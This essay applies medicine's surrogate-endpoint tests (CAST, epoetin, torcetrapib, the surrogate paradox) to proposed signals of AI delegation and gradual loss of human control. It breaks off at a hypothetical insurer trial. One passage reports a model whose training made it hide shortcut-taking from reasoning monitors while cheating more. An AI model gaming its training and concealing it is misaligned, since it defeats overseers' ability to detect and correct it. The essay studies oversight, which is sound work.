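# Validating early signals of AI delegation by the standards used for surrogate endpoints in medicine

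## What a surrogate endpoint is and what an AI delegation signal would stand in for

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, because that outcome is slow, rare or hard to observe. Medicine relies heavily on surrogates. People take drugs for high blood pressure mainly to avoid strokes and heart attacks, but a trial that waits for enough strokes is a huge undertaking, while a change in blood pressure can be measured early and in every patient. Each extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), and if the drug works, patients go without it in the meantime.

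People who study how societies might hand their decisions over to AI have a similar problem with timing. Delegation here means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise have made. If enough delegation ends with people unable to steer the economy at all, these researchers would want to know well before it happens, and to know which rules help. An obvious idea is to measure delegation in the industries and occupations that automate early, and to use that measure, a *sector signal*, as a stand-in for what is happening to human control everywhere. Medicine has decades of experience, some of it painful, in deciding when to trust a stand-in. No published study appears to have applied medicine's tests to a delegation signal, so using them here means reasoning by analogy.

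### The medical vocabulary

The standard definitions come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), part of the BEST resource that the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health maintain. A *biomarker* is a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease, or a response to an exposure or treatment. The working group reserves the term *clinical outcome* for measures of how a person feels, functions or survives. A *surrogate endpoint* is an endpoint that trials use as a substitute for measuring a clinical outcome directly. Researchers have scientific grounds to expect it to predict clinical benefit or harm, but it doesn't measure that benefit or harm itself. Statisticians often call the outcome that a surrogate replaces the *true endpoint*, a term that also fits outcomes that don't involve patients.

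Blood pressure is the usual example of a surrogate that works. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) lists a reduction in blood pressure as an accepted surrogate for reductions in stroke, heart attack and death. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, tested this against 18 randomised trials, each of which enrolled 825 to 17,354 people and followed them for an average of one to eight years. They graded diastolic pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading) A and systolic pressure B+ as surrogates for stroke. When they ran the same analysis for deaths, they could not estimate how large a reduction in blood pressure would reliably predict a benefit. That result fits poorly with the working group's inclusion of death. It doesn't rule out that lowering blood pressure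 saves lives, since people die of many things and the link to any one cause is noisy. But it does suggest that a good surrogate for one outcome can be much weaker for another, even in the same trials.

For this reason, one cannot sensibly call a measurement "a valid surrogate" without qualification. According to *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*, the concept is useful only if one names the outcome, the class of intervention and the population. In an example from the Institute for Progress, the time until a tumour starts growing again predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. Regulators use the term *context of use* for, roughly, the population, the intervention and the decision for which they have accepted a measurement.

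US regulators almost always mean a biomarker when they talk about validated surrogates, and a share of business decisions is not a biomarker. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* describes how Ciani and colleagues widened the definition to include intermediate outcomes, despite complaints that the term "intermediate outcome" was vague. The analogy with AI delegation relies only on the logic of substituting one measure for another, which does not depend on biology.

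### Describing, predicting, and showing what an intervention does

A measurement can describe the present, predict an outcome, or show how an intervention affects that outcome. A surrogate endpoint has to do the third, and most of the confusion about early signals comes from treating evidence for one of these uses as evidence for another. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis along nearly the same lines, into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Counterfactual prediction means predicting how things would have gone if the world had been different.

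One measurement can do several of these jobs, but each job needs separate evidence. Doctors use haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that tracks sugar levels, as a description when they find out who has type 2 diabetes. Regulators also accept a reduction in A1c as a surrogate for fewer of the small-vessel complications of diabetes, which required evidence about treatments. On the AI side, *Who's in Charge? (2026)* is also descriptive. It tracks signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models and finds a pronounced rise from June 2025 in conversations where users seem to have adopted distorted beliefs. This trend doesn't establish whether whole economies are losing control of their decisions, or how changing the chatbots would affect that.

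Prediction is harder to tell apart from surrogacy. A *prognostic marker* predicts an outcome, whether or not changing the marker would change the outcome. Hernán and colleagues use the example of heart failure, where a past stay in hospital may well predict death within five years, though nobody would propose to cut deaths by turning patients away. A good predictor can tell a doctor that this patient needs a decision, and leave the doctor none the wiser about which decision to make. (The vocabulary has a trap in it. In the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a "predictive biomarker" picks out the people who will respond to a treatment better or worse than others do, which is a narrower thing than the everyday word suggests.)

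A *leading indicator* is the economic counterpart of a prognostic marker. It moves before an outcome does and so helps to forecast it. The OECD's *Composite leading indicator (CLI)* combines several short-term economic series into an index meant to give early signals of turning points in the business cycle. The index works if it turns early and in the right direction, whether or not the component series cause recessions. If a finance minister propped up those series and changed nothing else in the economy, the main effect would be to make the forecast less accurate.

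Let S be the signal and T the true endpoint. A forecaster wants E[T | S], the average outcome among firms or patients with a given value of the signal. Someone choosing a policy wants E[T(1) − T(0)], where T(1) is the outcome with the intervention and T(0) the outcome without it. A surrogate is useful for choosing a policy when the early effect on the signal, E[S(1) − S(0)], reliably predicts that later effect on the outcome. Even perfect knowledge of E[T | S] does not guarantee this. *Statistics in the Age of AI (2026)* makes the general point that high predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect.

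In an invented example, firms under fierce competition delegate 80% of their decisions to AI, and 40% of those firms become unable to overrule their systems. Firms under less competition delegate 20%, and 10% of them lose that ability. Delegation therefore predicts loss of control very well. But suppose the competitive firms lose control because they also dismissed the staff who understood the work. A new rule then caps delegation at 20% everywhere. The remaining staff go back to signing most decisions, delegation in the competitive firms drops from 80% to 20%, and anyone relying on the old pattern expects only 10% of them to lose control. The figure stays at 40%, because the remaining staff can't tell good decisions from bad ones.

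Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't, so tumour response is a good prognostic marker. But it is a less reliable guide to whether a drug extends survival. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, discuss a comparison by Ritchie and colleagues of treatments across 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour. The correlation between a drug's effect on tumour response and its effect on survival was only 0.57, with an uncertainty range of 0.23 to 0.89. DeMets and colleagues require a valid surrogate to correlate strongly with the true endpoint, and the intervention's effect on the surrogate to capture its whole net effect on that endpoint. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes it as fairly common for candidates to meet the first requirement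 but not the second. In one notorious case, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack raised the death rate.

Hernán and colleagues point out that researchers can score a prediction against the data, but the accuracy of a causal estimate from observational data depends on assumptions about what causes what, which no algorithm can check from the data alone. Randomisation is the best way around this problem. So even if a sector signal forecast correctly for ten years, its record would still provide little evidence about whether lowering the signal does any good.

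### The outcome a sector signal would stand in for

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence through a long series of individually sensible decisions to use AI for work that people used to do. This could happen without any seizure of power, unlike in the more familiar stories of AI catastrophe, where machines take over abruptly.

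They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The more important part, they think, is that these systems need people to run. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideas have needed living people to spread them, which has put some limit on how harmful they could get.

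If AI can do all this work, institutions no longer depend on people to do it, and people lose much of their deliberate control over those institutions. Workers whom nobody needs can't threaten anyone by striking. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent. Competition pushes firms and states in the same direction, because those that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't. People also can't count on one institution to correct another. Companies that grow rich on AI can lobby against the rules meant to restrain them, and if the state supports citizens who no longer earn, they come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. In the end, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and Kulveit and colleagues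 expect the change to be effectively irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly write about disempowerment. Tkeshelashvili et al. (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that this idea is close to what they call loss of control. A test needs a more precise definition than either, so here *loss of human control* means a state in which people can no longer understand, overrule or redirect the decisions that run a system. This is narrower than disempowerment, since people could keep control in this sense and still be poor, but an observer might be able to recognise it.

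Early warning is needed mainly because the usual measures might look excellent while people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a fast-growing economy, and a state with less crime and better services, in which human influence is nonetheless declining. They want ways to detect and quantify this loss, but admit that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against. They propose a range of metrics, such as the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and early-warning indicators for feedback loops between the economy, culture and the state. They also leave open how to measure whether an intervention works. An early-warning indicator only has to predict the outcome, but judging whether an intervention works before the outcome arrives requires a surrogate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* takes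 up the same research priorities for military systems and suggests detection methods similar to time-series forecasting, which would again provide prediction.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out resistance, political mobilisation and open conflict. The charge is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer "not necessarily", because the pressures on each system spill over into the others. For example, people might try to use the state to protect their economic power while companies use their growing wealth to influence the state. But they argue for this answer more than they demonstrate it. Jedlička's objection also raises a problem for a sector signal. If rising delegation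 in one industry provokes strikes or new laws in others, a high reading could come before less delegation in the economy as a whole. Publishing the reading might even trigger that reaction. A milder form of this problem occurs in medicine, where doctors change a patient's treatment when they see the surrogate move. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* lists this among the reasons why a marker that predicts patients' outcomes can mislead about the effects of treatments.

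### Carrying the terms over

| In medicine | Blood-pressure example | For delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate endpoint | Blood pressure | Sector signal |
| True endpoint | Stroke | Economy-wide loss of human control |
| Treatment | A drug that lowers blood pressure | A rule or change of practice |
| Trial | A randomised comparison with placebo | A firm, sector or country where the change occurs |

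The treatment row is the easiest to get wrong. The treatment should be a rule or a change of practice. If it were the spread of AI, delegation would be the dose, and measuring a dose doesn't show its effect. The working group classes a surrogate as a kind of *response* biomarker, which shows a reaction to an exposure or intervention. A chart of rising delegation that isn't tied to any rule or change of practice is therefore not yet even a candidate. Suppose instead that a regulator requires banks to have a named person who can reverse any automated loan refusal within a day. The share of refusals that no person has examined could then respond to the rule, and we could ask whether we can learn anything from a fall in that share about control in the wider economy. The trial row also makes the delegation side look stronger than it is, because a bank that changes its practice is informative only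 if there are similar banks that didn't.

Someone might try to skip the evidence by arguing that delegation simply *is* loss of control, so that whoever measures the one has measured the other. Medicine does allow a move like this. Where a biomarker lies directly in the disease pathway, or is the disease itself, the working group says that it may count as validated, sometimes without extensive clinical evidence, and gives declining kidney function as an example. I don't think—

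a bank manager might reply—that I have lost control of a million routine decisions a day if I can inspect, reverse or stop any of them. The manager would have a point. A different bank might delegate very little and still have handed over the few decisions that bind all the rest. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list, as an unsolved problem, how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and until someone solves it the shortcut is closed.

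The worst gap in the mapping is that nobody has observed the true endpoint. Blood pressure became a validated surrogate because trials had recorded both blood pressure and strokes. The working group usually expects several randomised trials to show that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, and it holds that observational studies alone generally cannot validate a surrogate. No economy has yet lost human control in the sense above, so there are no outcomes to test a signal against. As Kulveit and colleagues write of the alignment that comes from depending on people, "we have never seen its absence". If they are also right that the loss is irreversible, the first observed case will come too late for anyone to use the data.

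There is also only one world economy, whereas testing a surrogate across trials requires many separate units, each with its own outcome. Hernán and colleagues warn that for some complex systems even a single experiment is impossible. Researchers could try out a rule in many firms, sectors or countries, but these trade and compete with one another, so a rule that lowers delegation in one may just move it to another. Researchers could instead use a smaller outcome that they can observe, such as whether a single firm has lost the ability to overrule its own systems. That would be a different endpoint from the one in the table, and changing the endpoint can matter a great deal. Using the same data from blood-pressure trials, Lassere and colleagues found a usable threshold for strokes but none for deaths.

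## How drugs improved a marker and harmed patients

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors develop ventricular extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has had time to fill. In the 1980s many doctors treated these beats as a surrogate for sudden death. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, quotes a summary of their reasoning by Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine. A heart with many extra beats pumps too little blood, and the beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills unless someone delivers a shock. Large epidemiological studies had linked between 25% and 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to arrhythmias (disturbed heart rhythms). Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors inferred that these drugs would save lives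 and prescribed them widely.

Each step had some support, but no large randomised trial had tested the last step, that reducing extra heartbeats would reduce deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to do so.

### The trial

Before randomising patients, the CAST investigators tested whether encainide, flecainide or moricizine, each at two doses, suppressed their extra heartbeats. Only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to that drug or a matching placebo.

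This run-in favored the theory because it removed the people in whom the drugs didn't improve the surrogate, so nobody could later blame a bad result on them. The patients on placebo had also responded to a drug, so the two groups differed only in whether they kept taking it.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped comparing encainide and flecainide with placebo because too many patients on the drugs were dying. At that point 33 of 730 patients on a drug (4.5%) had died of arrhythmia or suffered a cardiac arrest, against 9 of 725 on placebo (1.2%). The full count covered 1,498 patients, followed for a mean of ten months.

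| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Among patients on a drug, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs raised deaths from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent. They also raised deaths that the theory did not cover. Eleven patients on a drug died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs did this.

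The harm did not show up in milder events either. Fainting, angina, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups. A careful doctor who watched for all of them and saw the extra beats disappearing would have had no reason to stop the treatment.

Moricizine went on to a second trial, CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), a paper on the rationale for both trials, the investigators changed the protocol to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. Patients had to enter 4 to 90 days after a heart attack and have an ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out at each beat) of 0.40 or less. The investigators also allowed a higher dose and added a placebo group to the early dose-finding stage, which let them compare deaths from the start of treatment. CAST-II stopped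 early, partly because too many patients on moricizine died of cardiac causes in their first two weeks on the drug, and partly because the trial had little chance of showing a long-term benefit. A trial that begins its comparison only after an initial period on the drug can't detect these early deaths, because the patients who died never reach the comparison.

### Patients who responded lived longer

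Researchers later compared 1,778 patients from both trials whose extra beats had been easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats had been hard to suppress. The easy group had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest (relative risk 0.59). Its patients were older, but fewer of them had a history of heart failure or earlier heart attacks, and their hearts pumped better on average. Adjusting for such differences raised the relative risk only to 0.66.

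The surrogate's response to the drugs predicted survival in the same programme of trials that showed the drugs were killing people. Both findings can be true because the analysis compares one kind of patient with another, and a heart that settles down easily is probably healthier, with or without the drug. Before CAST, a cardiologist who kept good records would have noticed that patients did better when the drug reduced their extra beats, and could very reasonably have given the drug the credit.

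A regulator who required human sign-off on automated decisions could make the same mistake. If the firms where sign-off rose fastest kept control of their systems more often, the reason may be that they already had more experienced staff.

### Mechanism or marketing?

Howick uses CAST to warn about reasoning from mechanism. He argues that relying on a complex and poorly understood mechanism can be fatal, and that statistical evidence from randomised trials is often a better guide. Bennett Holman objects that this version leaves out how the medical profession came to rely on the mechanism. Leefmann sets out both accounts.

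In Holman's account, the experts never agreed. Bernard Lown, a prominent cardiologist who promoted the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients, mostly those with life-threatening or disabling arrhythmias, needed them suppressed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies then organised a conference to decide whether trials before approval had to count deaths or could use suppression of extra beats as a surrogate. Company money supported the cardiologist who led the expert panel, most of the speakers favoured the surrogate, and the chair, Holman reports, prevented critical discussion several times. The FDA accepted the surrogate, although several of its own members acknowledged that suppression didn't guarantee a therapeutic effect. The companies then ran a marketing campaign in which the same study sometimes appeared in several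 journals.

Leefmann, who accepts Holman's history for the sake of argument, calls the result "manufactured certainty". Drug companies paid to make an open question look settled, whereas tobacco companies had paid to create doubt about established findings.

Encainide would have been just as dangerous if no company had spent anything on persuasion, so Holman's history doesn't make the surrogate any more reliable. But the history does weaken Howick's general lesson, because Lown reasoned from the same mechanism and gave much more cautious advice. CAST didn't test that advice, since its protocol excluded patients with the most serious arrhythmias. Holman's history also adds to Howick's account of why the inference was unsafe by explaining why so many people acted on it anyway.

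Leefmann observes that interested parties had influenced the standard for these drugs before the regulator accepted it, so good trial procedures did not remove their influence. The trials were sound tests of whether the drugs suppressed extra beats, and they met the accepted standard. Firms that sell AI systems would have a similar interest in which delegation signal is chosen. For example, a vendor would presumably favour the rate of human sign-off if its software could raise that rate by adding an "approve" button.

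### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

In 1996 Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew four causal diagrams of how a surrogate can mislead. Fleming later explained them in a talk that appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Each diagram has arrows running from a disease to the true endpoint, some through the surrogate and some not. The diagrams differ in which arrows the treatment affects. The delegation counterparts below are invented.

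The simplest failure is a surrogate that is not on the causal path. The disease affects both the surrogate and the outcome, but changing the surrogate does not change the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV who have high counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus depletes, are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. Interleukin-2 raises CD4 counts, but Fleming says that giving it late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission, because the count plays no part in causing transmission. He gives no figures, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the diagram than as evidence for it.

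Suppose that firms whose staff often override their AI systems rarely lose control of them, because people who know the work can see when the system is wrong. A regulator who noticed this pattern might set a quota for overrides. Staff would then reverse decisions more or less at random to meet it, without understanding the work any better.

Something similar has happened in training an AI model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such cheating became 61% rarer, but signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2%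 to 36.4%.

A surrogate can also lie on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. If the treatment blocks that path and leaves the others open, patients benefit less than the change in the surrogate suggests. Fleming's talk gives no completed trial as an example, but it describes a surrogate that researchers considered using. Some enterococci, a type of bacteria, resist the antibiotic vancomycin, and patients who carry them in the gut risk bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would have needed more than 1,000 patients, so researchers were interested in measuring instead whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut. Fleming objected that the bacteria also live on the skin, and that a level too low to detect isn't zero.

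*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) recounts that the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced visible plaque in the brain, that later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and that the manufacturer withdrew it. Plaque may be one of several causes of the disease, in which case the drug treated that cause and left the others untouched. If plaque is only a by-product, aducanumab failed for the same reason as interleukin-2. We can't tell which explanation is right from the drug's failure alone.

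A bank could have the same problem. A rule might bring back human review of loan refusals, and the reviewers might do it well. But if an outside supplier's software decides which applications reach them, and nobody at the bank knows how to change it, the bank has lost control of its lending even though its control over refusals has improved.

A surrogate endpoint can also miss a real benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have weak immune systems and suffer serious infections. Researchers expected gamma-interferon to help their bodies kill bacteria, and they planned to use bacterial killing as the endpoint, mainly to avoid giving half of the children three placebo injections a week. They worried that this measure might mislead them, so they ran a 12-month trial with the clinical endpoint instead. Early results showed that the drug reduced the clinical endpoint by 70% but had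 no effect on bacterial killing, so the researchers would have rejected a very good drug if they had relied on the surrogate. Fleming could only guess that the drug killed bacteria at a level too low to detect or helped the body take up antibiotics.

A delegation signal could fail to show the benefit of a good rule in the same way. Suppose the signal is the share of decisions that AI systems make, and a new rule requires hospitals to run their pharmacies by hand one day a month. The share would barely change, but the staff would remember how to do the work and could take it back from the AI systems, which is a large part of having control.

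### When the treatment does something else as well

Fleming and DeMets's remaining diagram covers treatments that affect the outcome through mechanisms outside the disease process. Fleming puts encainide and flecainide in this category. He says they tripled the death rate, but the full count gives a ratio of about 2.4. He also includes milrinone and flosequinan, which made the heart pump better but increased deaths.

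Patients with kidney failure usually have too few red blood cells. Epoetin, a drug that stimulates the body to make more, raises their haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells. A randomised trial compared a standard dose with a dose high enough to bring haematocrit back to normal. Within each arm, the risk of death was 30% lower for every 10 points of higher haematocrit. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points, but deaths rose by 30% instead of falling by the 25% or more that this pattern suggested. Fleming attributes the harm to effects unrelated to red cells, probably including blood clots.

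A stronger correlation would not have prevented this, as an invented example shows. Suppose that serious errors occur only in decisions that no person has reviewed, and that the signal is the share of decisions left unreviewed. At first, a firm leaves 500 of every 1,000 decisions unreviewed, and 1% of those go badly wrong, which makes 5 errors. A new rule then limits unreviewed decisions to 200 per 1,000. To comply with little extra work, the firm moves its reviewers from hard cases to easy ones. Of the 200 decisions now left unreviewed, 4% go badly wrong, which makes 8 errors. The signal has improved by 60%, but the number of errors has risen by 60%.

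Something similar happened in a randomised trial of finasteride. Men on the drug had fewer prostate cancers than men on placebo, but more of them had high-grade cancers, which are more likely to kill. The lower number of cancers was therefore a doubtful guide to deaths, because the drug had also changed the mix of high-grade and low-grade cancers.

Improvements in cholesterol have predicted better outcomes for patients with some treatments but not with others. An analysis of 50 trials of early treatments, including diets and several classes of drug, found that they lowered LDL cholesterol by 10% without improving overall survival. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell, but other deaths rose. Statins then lowered LDL by 30%, and patients lived longer. By then lipids looked like a reliable surrogate. Torcetrapib, given with a statin, raised HDL (the "good" cholesterol) and lowered LDL, but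 its trial ended early, with more deaths, heart attacks and strokes among the patients who took it. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin had also lowered cholesterol but increased cardiac events in a randomised trial.

Fleming calls this the problem of *bridging*, which means carrying a surrogate over from the treatments that established it to one that works differently. When an audience member suggested testing a surrogate against many classes of treatment, he agreed that this would help but pointed out that the evidence on lipids had seemed to be of that kind until torcetrapib. The same problem would arise if someone showed that a sign-off rate tracks control under staffing rules and then applied it to a liability rule, or if firms started to meet the staffing rules with new software.

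Haemoglobin A1c has a mixed record as a surrogate for outcomes other than the small-vessel complications of diabetes. Troglitazone lowered A1c, but its makers withdrew it because it damaged livers. Rosiglitazone and muraglitazar appeared to raise the risk of death, stroke and heart attack. In the ACCORD trial, aggressive treatment to bring A1c down to normal increased mortality. These results don't refute the narrower claim that regulators accepted, which is that lowering A1c reduces small-vessel complications. By contrast, the FDA approved Jardiance based on its effect on blood glucose, and Hsiao and colleagues note that results two years later showed it also reduced cardiovascular deaths.

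### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians speak of a *surrogate paradox* when an intervention improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the intervention makes the outcome worse. Encainide, epoetin and torcetrapib fit this description, but interleukin-2 and aducanumab do not, since by these accounts they only failed to help. Establishing causation rather than correlation does not rule out the paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that it can occur even when the treatment improves the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate causes better outcomes on average.

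Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways in which it can come about. The most familiar is a direct effect of the treatment that works against its effect through the surrogate. In an invented example, a rule raises the share of automated decisions that a person signs off by 40 percentage points, and every point prevents 0.2 uncaught errors per 1,000 decisions. The rule also sets a deadline for each signature, so that reviewers rush cases they would once have taken slowly, and this adds 12 errors per 1,000. The change in errors is

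(40 × −0.2) + 12 = −8 + 12 = +4.

Sign-off has increased, and more sign-off prevents errors, but there are now 4 more errors per 1,000 decisions than before. Anyone who looked only at sign-off would have reported 8 fewer errors per 1,000.

Whether a bigger improvement in the signal would help depends on whether the 12 extra errors are fixed or increase with sign-off. If the deadline causes 12 extra errors regardless of the number of signatures, sign-off would have to rise by more than 60 points before the rule did any good. But the hurry may well grow with the number of signatures. If each additional point adds 0.3 errors, it does more harm than good, and no increase is large enough. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes a similar distinction for cancer drugs. Larger improvements in the surrogate can still predict longer survival if a drug's lethal toxicity is unrelated to its effect on the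 surrogate, but they may bring no gain in survival if toxicity rises in proportion to the benefit.

Confounding can also produce the paradox. An unaccounted-for factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, as the general health of the heart probably did in the comparison between easy and hard suppression. Randomising the treatment doesn't remove this problem, because it doesn't randomise the surrogate, whose level after treatment begins also depends on each patient's characteristics.

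The last route is the least obvious, because it needs neither a direct effect nor a confounder. The treatment may move the surrogate in one set of people, while the surrogate matters for a different set. Let *a* be the number of points by which a rule raises sign-off in a given firm, and *b* the number of errors per 1,000 decisions that each extra point prevents there. The average benefit is

E[*ab*] = E[*a*] E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*),

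where the covariance is negative if the rule has most effect on sign-off in the firms where sign-off does least good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all firms have expert reviewers, who prevent 0.3 errors with each extra point. In the other half the reviewers don't understand the work and overturn so many correct decisions that each extra point adds 0.1 errors. On average a point prevents 0.1 errors. The expert firms already sign off everything, so the rule changes nothing there, while in the other firms it raises sign-off by 60 points. The average rise is 30 points, and multiplying the averages suggests 3 fewer errors per 1,000. In fact the expert firms see no change and the others see 6 more errors, an average of 3 more.

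This example ought to trouble a regulator more than the deadline example. A good inspector could spot a harmful deadline by visiting a firm, but here the rule has not gone wrong in any single place, and both averages that a regulator would normally publish are favourable. This also seems a likely way for a real rule to fail, since firms that take oversight seriously tend to have oversight already.

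### Conditions that rule the paradox out

The statistician Tyler VanderWeele turned these routes into three questions about a proposed surrogate, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reproduces. Could the treatment harm the outcome directly? Could confounding explain the association between the surrogate and the outcome? Could the treatment affect the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate affects the outcome in others? If the answer to all three is "probably not", researchers can have more confidence in the surrogate. But the answers are judgements, and a cardiologist in 1987 might have answered "probably not" to all three.

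Formal conditions do better, at least on paper. Let higher values be better for both the surrogate S and the outcome T. Write m₁(s) for the average outcome among treated people whose surrogate has the value s, and m₀(s) for the same average among untreated people. Three conditions together are enough:

- The treatment shifts the surrogate upwards across its whole range, so that for every value s at least as many treated as untreated people lie above it.
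- Among untreated people, the average outcome m₀(s) never gets worse as s rises.
- At every value of the surrogate, treated people do at least as well as untreated people, so m₁(s) ≥ m₀(s).

The proof takes one line:

E[T(1)] = E[m₁(S(1))] ≥ E[m₀(S(1))] ≥ E[m₀(S(0))] = E[T(0)].

The first inequality uses the third condition, and the second inequality uses the other two. In the deadline example the third condition fails, because a firm under the rule makes more errors than a firm with the same sign-off rate and no deadline. Similarly, a patient in CAST who had few extra beats because of flecainide was presumably in more danger than a patient who had few extra beats without the drug.

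Hsiao and colleagues describe two weaknesses in conditions of this sort. They are sufficient but not necessary, so a treatment can violate them and still do good, which makes a violation hard to interpret. Researchers can also check them only in a study that recorded the outcome. Surrogates are meant for later studies that didn't, where researchers have to assume that surrogate and outcome are still related in the same way. The 2016 paper on excluding the paradox presents its criteria as an advance because they involve only observed data and are therefore testable. This improves on conditions that depend on what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment, but it doesn't help with a new study in which nobody has observed the outcome. The more recent method in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, by Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), still needs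 a set of assumptions to rule out the paradox.

Hsiao and colleagues therefore try to measure how fragile a conclusion is. They start from the relationship between surrogate and outcome in the earlier study and generate many altered versions of it, some closer to the original than others. They then run the new study's surrogate values through each version and see how often the treatment appears harmful. The conclusion is fairly safe only if it takes a large departure from the earlier relationship to produce harm. They acknowledge that the difficulty is deciding which departures to consider. Torcetrapib would have looked safe to anyone who considered only departures of the size seen with statins.

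When many earlier trials exist, Shafie Khorassani and colleagues estimate the probability that the next one will show a benefit on the surrogate and harm on the outcome. The risk of this paradox depends on the size of the treatment effects as well as their correlation across trials. If treatments have small effects on the outcome, there is some risk even when those effects are strongly correlated with effects on the surrogate, because a slight change can turn a small benefit into harm. If the benefits on both are large, the risk can be negligible even when the correlation is low. Their method also lets the risk differ between groups of patients, since a surrogate may be safe for most people but not for everyone.

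Both calculations require at least one study that recorded the surrogate and the outcome together, and no such study exists for delegation and economy-wide loss of control. A regulator with access to firms' records could check the first condition, that a rule had raised sign-off across the whole range of firms. The other two conditions involve the outcome, so nobody can check them until someone has recorded, in at least some firms or sectors, who lost control and who kept it, with and without the rule.

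## Testing a surrogate within one study

Suppose a study did record both a delegation signal and loss of control in the same firms. Statisticians have worked since the late 1980s on what such a study can establish, and one hypothetical trial can illustrate most of their methods.

A regulator picks 500 of 1,000 insurers at random and requires them to employ people who can settle claims by hand. Z is 1 for insurers under the rule and 0 for the rest. Six months later, the regulator records the surrogate S, which is 1 if an insurer's AI settles more than half of its claims without anyone looking at them ("heavy delegation") and 0 otherwise ("light delegation"). After two years, inspectors tell every insurer to pause its AI, reverse a batch of decisions and change how it handles one type of claim. The true endpoint T, which here is measured for each insurer, not for the whole economy, is 1 if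 the insurer fails to carry out these instructions.

| | Without the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Light delegation | 24 of 150 fail (16%) | 36 of 300 fail (12%) |
| Heavy delegation | 126 of 350 fail (36%) | 64 of 200 fail (32%) |
| All insurers | 150 of 500 fail (30%) | 100 of 500 fail (20%) |

### Prentice's definition and the four criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a measurement is a surrogate only if testing the hypothesis that treatment does not affect it is also a valid test of the hypothesis that treatment does not affect the true endpoint. The definition leaves out the size of the effect because Prentice thought a qualitative link would be much easier to apply. Whether a measurement is a surrogate also depends on which treatments are being compared.

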